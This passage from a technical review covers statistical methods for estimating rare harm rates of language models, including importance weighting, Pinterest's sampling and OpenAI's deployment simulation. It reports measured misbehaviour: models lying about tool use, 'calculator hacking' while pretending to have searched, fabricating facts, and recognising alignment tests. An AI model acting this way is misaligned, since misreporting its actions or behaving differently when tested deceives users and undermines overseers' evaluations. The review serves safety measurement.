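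The direct counts are too small to check the lowest probabilities. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, a count from 10,000 responses has a 37% chance of being zero. The researchers left requests with zero counts out of the comparison, so the remaining counts would average about 1.6 instead of 1. If the true probability is 1 in 100,000, any nonzero count gives a rate at least ten times too high, so even a perfect estimate would look like a severe underestimate. The comparison is more informative around 1 in 1,000, although a count of ten in 10,000 still has a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 18 in 10,000.

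### When the sample contains the wrong failures

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, used larger direct counts and found much bigger errors. They estimated how often Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, writes insecure code after being trained to avoid it. Their proposals reverse the effect of that training partly or fully, or go further than a full reversal, until failures are common enough to count. The study covered 41 targets, each with at least five failures in an independent direct count. Some of those counts used more than 100,000 responses.

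They computed two estimates from one batch of 1,024 labelled responses, starting with the plain weighted estimate. The second, which they prefer, extends the logarithm of the failure rate in a straight line from the proposal to the target, using its slope at the proposal. They also tried weighting with a proposal tuned on a labelled preliminary sample, as Angell and colleagues do.

For each method, the table gives the median factor by which its estimates missed the direct count, in either direction. It also gives the spread, which is the factor by which the ratio of estimate to count typically varies. A perfect method would score 1 on both.

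| Estimate | Short expressions: median error | Spread | Whole functions: median error | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted | 1.35 | 1.55 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
| Weighted, tuned proposal | 1.19 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 4.10 |
| Extrapolated | 1.36 | 1.78 | 1.39 | 2.36 |

Weighting with a tuned proposal was the most accurate method for the 29 short expressions, where each failure takes a single form, but it needed about four times as many labels. For the 12 whole-function targets, all three methods still had small median errors, but the weighted estimates were occasionally wrong by a huge factor. Reichherzer and colleagues traced these errors by checking what share of the failures in each direct count were programs that also appeared among the failures from the proposals. The next table gives each estimate as a multiple of the direct count for six of the 12 targets.

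| Direct count | Share also sampled | Weighted | Weighted, tuned | Extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 in 175,104 | 0% | 0.013 | 0.016 | 1.31 |
| 5 in 50,000 | 0% | 11 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| 8 in 100,000 | 12% | 0.041 | 0.055 | 0.12 |
| 23 in 20,480 | 61% | 4.56 | 1.58 | 1.26 |
| 20 in 5,120 | 90% | 1.32 | 1.55 | 5.03 |
| 37 in 5,120 | 100% | 0.94 | 1.01 | 1.21 |

In the first row, the weighted estimate is 77 times too low. Its 95% bootstrap interval, from 0.008 to 0.02 times the direct count, looks precise but is also far too low, because resampling a batch can't reveal a kind of failure that the batch doesn't contain. In the second row, the estimate is 11 times too high because one rare failure appeared once and carried nearly all the weight. The width of its interval, from 0.19 to 52 times the direct count, is some indication that the estimate is unreliable.

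The second and third rows come from a task in which the model converts a file from one format to another. The training taught the model to use a safe file loader, so reversing that training would mainly bring back the unsafe one. But in every failure found by these two direct counts, the code used the safe loader and didn't catch a particular error. The benchmark counts this as a security failure, though it doesn't show that the code is unsafe. A safety test set built from known failures could similarly miss the remaining harm in live traffic if that harm comes from a type of prompt nobody thought to include.

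In a separate experiment on 35 targets, the researchers moved the proposals further from the targets. After a moderate move, every weighted estimate was within a factor of three of its direct count, but for one target a single response supplied 99.1% of the estimate. After a slightly larger move, the new batch didn't include that response, and that target's estimate fell to 1/283 of the direct count. The median error across all the targets was still only 1.33. An analyst could have noticed the danger by checking the largest contribution in the first batch, but not in the second, because that response was missing.

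The extrapolated estimates avoided the worst misses, and 37 of the 41 were within a factor of three of the direct count. The extrapolation relies on a straight line, which is wrong when failures at the proposal are already so common that the rate is levelling off. The direct counts are also imprecise, which limits what agreement within a factor of three can show. With five failures, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about a third of the observed rate to 2.3 times it.

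### Methods without importance weights

Logit-path extrapolation, an earlier method, also extrapolates along a straight line. It blends the target model with a less safe variant in different proportions and measures the rate of harmful responses at several blends where they are common. It then fits a line to the logarithms of these rates and extends it to the unblended target to estimate the target's own rate.

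The method's main test used Qwen 3 4B and harmful HarmBench requests that the model never complied with in 100 responses. The task was to predict which requests would produce at least one compliant response in 100,000. The method separated these requests from the rest as well as direct sampling did with up to 30 times as many responses. It also did better than plain importance weighting with the less safe variant as the proposal, which in turn did better than self-normalised weighting.

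That result measures how well the method sorts prompts, not how accurately it estimates their rates. Reichherzer and colleagues provide some evidence on accuracy. On 32 of their targets, a line through four blends was off by a median factor of 2.11, while their own extrapolation from one blend, with the same number of labels, was off by a median factor of 1.35.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, do not use a second model. They generate many responses from the target model in parallel, pausing at intervals to group the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to end in harm. At each pause they copy some responses from the groups that seem more likely to end in harm, drop some from the others, and adjust the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. They prove that the estimate is unbiased for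 any number of responses and any way of grouping them, but it is still zero if no finished response is harmful.

### From fixed prompts to a rate in live traffic

A direct count on fixed prompts can check a method's estimates of h(x), the probability of harm on each prompt x. With enough responses, it can also reveal missed failures and skewed estimates, as it did for the insecure code. But every study here used the same prompts for the estimate and the count, so none tested the prompt weights or how well the prompts cover traffic.

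Even exact values of h(x) may not help much with a small test set. They greatly reduce the error if all dangerous prompts have the same chance of leading to harm, but not if a few always lead to harm and the rest never do. The same is true of running each prompt many times in Example B.

Real prompts seem closer to the second case than one might hope. Angell and colleagues took 309 of their requests and had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each. The estimated probability of harm often changed by several orders of magnitude between wordings, which even a precise estimate for the test set's wording alone would not reveal. For one request, Phi-4's probability was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most harmful rewording. Even if the other 24 rewordings were completely safe, the average over all 26 versions would be 0.7%, nearly 8,000 times the probability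 for the original wording.

The choice of prompts also limits what these results show about ordinary use. Angell and colleagues explain that they needed prompts with a measurable chance of harm, because otherwise they would have no direct count to check their estimates against. For future work, they suggest modelling ordinary users' prompts and estimating harm rates on those.

An experiment with a known count of harmful responses could also test prompt weighting. A developer could label responses to a large pool of prompts, treat the pool as live traffic, and draw many small, deliberately skewed test sets from it. The pool's harm rate would be known except for grader errors, so comparing it with the reweighted estimates would measure their bias, skew and interval coverage on real prompts. The pool would still have to resemble live traffic, which a developer can check only by comparing forecasts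 with what users encounter after release.

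## Measurements on live traffic

Pinterest and OpenAI have both published measurements of how often harm occurs in live use. Pinterest draws a skewed sample of what its users see and corrects for the skew with weights. OpenAI replays past conversations with a new model before release to forecast how often harm will occur, then compares the forecasts with what users encounter.

### Pinterest's daily estimate

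Dobi and colleagues estimate the share of views on Pinterest that go to content breaking a given rule. Let C be the number of views an item receives in a day, and s a risk score from the company's existing safety models. Each draw selects an item for labelling with probability

q ∝ C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

The exponents ν and γ control how strongly the draw favours popular and risky items. The small constant ε gives every viewed item some chance, and items without a score get the day's median score. A language model labels the sampled items, and the estimate is

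estimated rate = Σ (C/q) × h / Σ (C/q)

An item's share of live views is proportional to C, so its importance weight is C/q up to a constant, and weighting by C/q gives the self-normalised estimate. When both exponents are 1, the views cancel and the weight is proportional to 1/(s + ε). Violations with low scores therefore have larger weights than those with high scores.

The constant ε has the same effect as mixing live prompts into a test set. If scores average 0.2, an ε of 0.022 makes about a tenth of the draws depend on views alone and limits the weights to about 10. In Dobi and colleagues' simulation, ε was one millionth, so the weights had almost no limit.

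Pinterest uses the normal confidence interval described earlier. Its dashboards show the interval's width, the share of sampled items that break the rule, and the Kish effective sample size.

Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 items, 0.5% of which broke the rule, and compared sampling by views alone with sampling by views times score. They report negligible bias and clearly narrower intervals with the score. Their published settings are enough to estimate roughly what 10,000 draws would give.

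| | Views only | Views × score |
|---|---|---|
| Violations in the sample | 50 | 197 |
| Kish effective sample size | 10,000 | 3,800 |
| Harm-specific effective sample size | 10,000 | 36,000 |
| Relative standard error | 14% | 7% |

Using the score cuts the variance by about three quarters, but it also cuts the Kish effective sample size by 62%. Tuning the exponents to keep the effective sample size high would undo the improvement in variance. Dobi and colleagues also give a rule of thumb for computing the interval's width from the Kish effective sample size when weights don't vary much. Here it would make the interval about three times too wide.

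In production, using the score raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. These factors are upper limits on the reduction in variance, because violations with low scores still have large weights. If the share rises 11-fold but a tenth of violating views come from items with a weight of 2, the variance falls less than fourfold. Dobi and colleagues report that a few high-weight items can sway a day's estimate, especially when the violation is very rare.

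Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each of these policy areas, and can detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% of the average rate. If those figures follow the formula in the paper, each daily sample is as informative as a random sample containing roughly 500 to 900 violations. The equivalent number is about 10 in Example A and 0.02 in Example B. Pinterest's experience therefore supports the estimator when violations are a small share of views but numerous in the sample. It provides little evidence about how the estimator performs on test sets with one or two harmful items.

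### Known and unknown draw probabilities

Pinterest knows q because its own software draws the sample, though it approximates the probabilities from a stored threshold when it samples without replacement. With a hand-built test set, the analyst has to estimate the weights.

Known probabilities also make the weights easier to check. When Pinterest changes its scoring model, the team estimates the rate from two samples, one based on the old scores and one on the new, and confirms that the estimates agree within sampling error. A worse score should widen the interval without shifting the estimate. Developers could run a similar check with two safety test sets built by different teams. If the weights are right and both sets cover live traffic, the two reweighted harm rates should also agree within sampling error.

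Even Pinterest has no full count to compare with the estimates, and it keeps the absolute rates confidential. Dobi and colleagues say that labelling quality and changes in topic often cause more day-to-day variation than sampling error does. Larger samples don't reduce the variation from these two sources.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Williams and colleagues avoid weights by starting from a uniform sample of past ChatGPT traffic. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and have the new model write the next response. An automated grader checks these responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of responses it flags is the forecast. After release, the same grader checks a sample of the new model's live responses.

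The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, about 700,000 of them from GPT-5.4. It excluded business accounts, API use, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models.

The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts after the release, but before anyone on the team had inspected the outcomes. Later they corrected two data errors, and both corrections made the simulation look worse against its competitors.

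One competing forecast was that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Another used the "Challenging Prompts" tests. For each category, the researchers fitted a straight line relating the logarithms of the test failure rate and the live rate for three earlier models, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's live rate. This method converts a skewed test result into a live rate without weights, but it requires past live rates, and three points are very few for fitting a line.

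The table gives some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses.

| Category | Simulation | Previous model's rate | Challenging prompts | Live rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 88.7 | 53.9 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 18.6 | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 12.0 | 13.3 | 0.7 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
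| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | none | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | none | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | none | 35.2 |

The simulation was good at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Of the 13 harmful-content rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly for 12 (92%), compared with 7 (54%) using the challenging prompts. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, and the rest are retrospective. Three of the six wrong predictions from the challenging prompts were on extremism, where that test had no failures for any model and so couldn't show a change.

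The simulation's forecasts of the rates themselves were less impressive. Compared with assuming no change, they did better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). The researchers scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed count, which gives common behaviours the most influence. Without the fabricated-facts category, the average would have favoured the simulation. OpenAI later said that its grader for fabricated facts has relatively low precision, so this comparison is weak evidence either way.

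The simulation beat the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but only 3 of the other 9. Developers mostly need forecasts for the categories that change, although they can't know in advance which those are.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The live rate was 21 times the forecast. Sampling error does not explain the gap, because 200,000 conversations would contain about 70 cases at the live rate and about three at the forecast rate.

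OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across the releases, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. The simulation therefore gives the right order of magnitude for most categories.

### Traffic shift and test environment

A forecast can fail because users' conversations have changed, or because the model behaves differently in the simulation than in the live product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in simulation on its own live conversations and on GPT-5.2's. Any gap between the simulated rate on its own conversations and the live rate comes from the test environment, while the gap between the two simulated rates comes from the change in traffic.

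Most of the largest errors came from the environment, including most of the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Importance weights can only correct for the change in traffic, so even exact weights would have left most of the calculator hacking error.

The mix of prompts can still matter for a safety test set. Both samples in this comparison came from ChatGPT, a few months apart. A set of deliberately difficult prompts differs from live traffic far more, as the 60-fold to more than 1,200-fold gaps in the opening section show. Even if reweighting removed such a gap, an environment error of the size found here could remain.

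The environment error has continued in later releases. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold when it simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own traffic, and says that chance can't explain all the individual errors. OpenAI also says it could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts because the simulation had changed too much.

OpenAI has since put more emphasis on relative changes. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks and reported about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than with GPT-5.6 Sol. An error that multiplies both models' rates by the same factor cancels in such a comparison. But users can't work out from a relative change alone how often the misbehaviour occurs.

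### How often models recognise a test

Williams and colleagues also measured how easily a model can tell tests from real use by asking GPT-5.2 to classify complete transcripts. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of live conversations and about 5.1% of simulated ones.

These figures measure how well the model can detect a test when asked, not how often it thinks about being tested. GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was in an alignment test in 0.018% of live conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of traditional alignment tests. These tests were mostly coding tasks, exam questions and invented scenarios, with obvious cues such as a request for a particular solution file. A safety test set made of real users' prompts may be much harder to recognise.

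High recognition is a problem for weighting even if the model behaves the same way in tests as in live use. Suppose an analyst weights prompts only by whether the detector classifies them as tests, and it classifies 98.9% of the test prompts that way. The other 1.1% then have to represent almost 95% of live traffic, so each gets a weight of about 86. A set of 1,000 test prompts would have a Kish effective sample size of about 12. If the detector classifies every test prompt as a test, most live traffic has no counterpart in the set.

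### Public conversations in place of private ones

Outside researchers can't sample ChatGPT's live traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 unweighted conversations from the public dataset WildChat. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private traffic. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

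Nobody has published a weighted version of this experiment, so how much of the gap weighting could close is unknown. Three things limit it.

First, the 1.75-fold error includes the environment error, which would affect WildChat prompts too. Even weights that made WildChat resemble recent traffic perfectly should therefore reduce the error only to about 1.75-fold.

Second, uneven weights add noise. A behaviour with a rate of 1 in 100,000 is expected to appear only once in the whole WildChat sample. If the weights halve the harm-specific effective sample size, the effective expected count falls to 0.5.

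Third, WildChat lacks some kinds of conversation. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) describe it in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* as short chats from 2023 and 2024, of which about two thirds have at most two user messages and 3% contain only a greeting. Weights could reduce the share of greetings and increase the share of long conversations, but they could not add conversations in which a model uses present-day tools over many steps.

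Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger in six categories tied to such work, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold across all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. A few extreme errors or a different kind of average probably explains the figure. The larger errors in these categories still suggest that missing conversation types cause much of the error.

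Weighting therefore seems most promising for harassment, sexual content and other harms that arise in ordinary chat. OpenAI could test this with little extra work, since it already has graded responses to the WildChat prompts and could estimate each topic's current share from its own traffic.

### Multiplying failure rates by prevalence

Yu and colleagues propose multiplying each category's benchmark failure rate by its prevalence in WildChat, which requires no private data. Their published results for Claude 3 Haiku contain an apparent error. They list 1.15% of queries for violence and extremism and 0.12% for sexual content, but their formula gives 0.15% and 0.90%. The two entries seem to be swapped, though neither matches the formula exactly even after switching them back. Their discussion describes sexual content as the more common exposure, which agrees with the formula.

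No live count exists to check these estimates against. The formula's values are 8 to 11 times the live rates that Williams and colleagues found for sexual content and violence with GPT-5.4. This comparison isn't a fair test, because the models and users differ and a response that isn't a refusal may still be harmless. Still, one would expect the formula to give higher values if benchmark prompts are harder than typical prompts on the same topic. Yu and colleagues say they aim to show how prevalence affects risk, not to estimate risk precisely.

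One estimate extends the idea to US teenagers who ask chatbots for mental-health advice. It multiplies an estimated 5.4 million such teenagers by an assumed frequency of use, each company's share of users, the prevalence of each problem, and measures of severity and response quality. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below the chosen standard 12.5% of the time, but the estimated burden was 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is mainly because the estimate assigns 46,200 relevant conversations a month to GPT-5.6 Sol and 2,300 to Claude, so the comparison depends heavily on the assumed shares of users.

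### How quickly prompts change

Weights based on old traffic also go out of date. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) sorted WildChat's English prompts by date into 12 periods between April 2023 and May 2024. They compared the periods using MAUVE, a score that is close to 1 when two collections contain similar kinds of text in similar proportions and close to 0 when they don't.

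Random halves of the data should look alike, and they scored 0.96 on average. Earlier and later prompts scored 0.54, and the score fell as the time between them grew. In a small manual review, later prompts tended to be longer and contain more detailed instructions. Prompts from different places scored only 0.05, so a test set weighted to match one country's traffic may fit another country's badly.

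A MAUVE score can't be converted into an error in a harm rate. The score can change because prompts get longer, even if they are no more dangerous, and it might stay the same after a tiny rise in one dangerous category. In addition, WildChat's users had chosen a free service that published their conversations, and the mix of users may have changed faster than ChatGPT's.

The comparison of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4's conversations is more direct because it measures the effect on misbehaviour rates. The change in traffic between the winter of 2025–26 and March 2026 altered the simulated rates by a factor of at most about 2.5. Williams and colleagues also found that a typical rate varied more from week to week within one release than between one release and the next, although updates to the model's instructions contributed to this. They suggest using the most recent traffic available. For a reweighted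 test set, that would mean updating the weights with each new forecast, which takes little work because the test responses don't need new labels.

### What a check after release cannot settle

No published study appears to have used self-normalised weights to match a safety test set to a live model's traffic, forecast a harm rate from it and checked the forecast after release, although a short literature search could have missed one. Pinterest weights its samples to measure current rates, not to forecast future ones. OpenAI checks unweighted forecasts. Yu and colleagues weight their results but have no live rates to check them against.

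Even if the forecast matches the live rate in OpenAI's study, both can be wrong, because they come from the same grader. Correcting for grader errors requires human labels, as described earlier. The check also covers only models that a company releases, so if a forecast harm rate is high enough to stop a release, nobody learns whether it was right. The conversations that OpenAI excluded, such as those of business customers, may also have different harm rates.

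Some harms are too rare to measure in a sample of live traffic. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. The search for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's live traffic had a higher threshold, about 1 in 35,000, because the researchers assumed only that their audit would detect a type that appeared at least ten times among 700,000 conversations.

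Skewing the sample towards risky conversations would help, but perhaps not enough. Pinterest's best result was an 11.4-fold increase in the share of violations. If a risk score for conversations worked equally well, the same number of graded responses could at best reach a rate of about 1 in 2.3 million. The skew would also make a new kind of failure harder to find if the failure got a low risk score.

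For even rarer harms, Angell and colleagues combine their reweighting of responses with extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large values. They use estimates for individual requests to predict the average and worst-case probability of harm on untested requests. This can extend a test set to more requests of the same kind, but it can't determine what share of live traffic such requests make up. For a harm that occurs once in 10 million conversations, that share may be as hard to measure as the harm itself.
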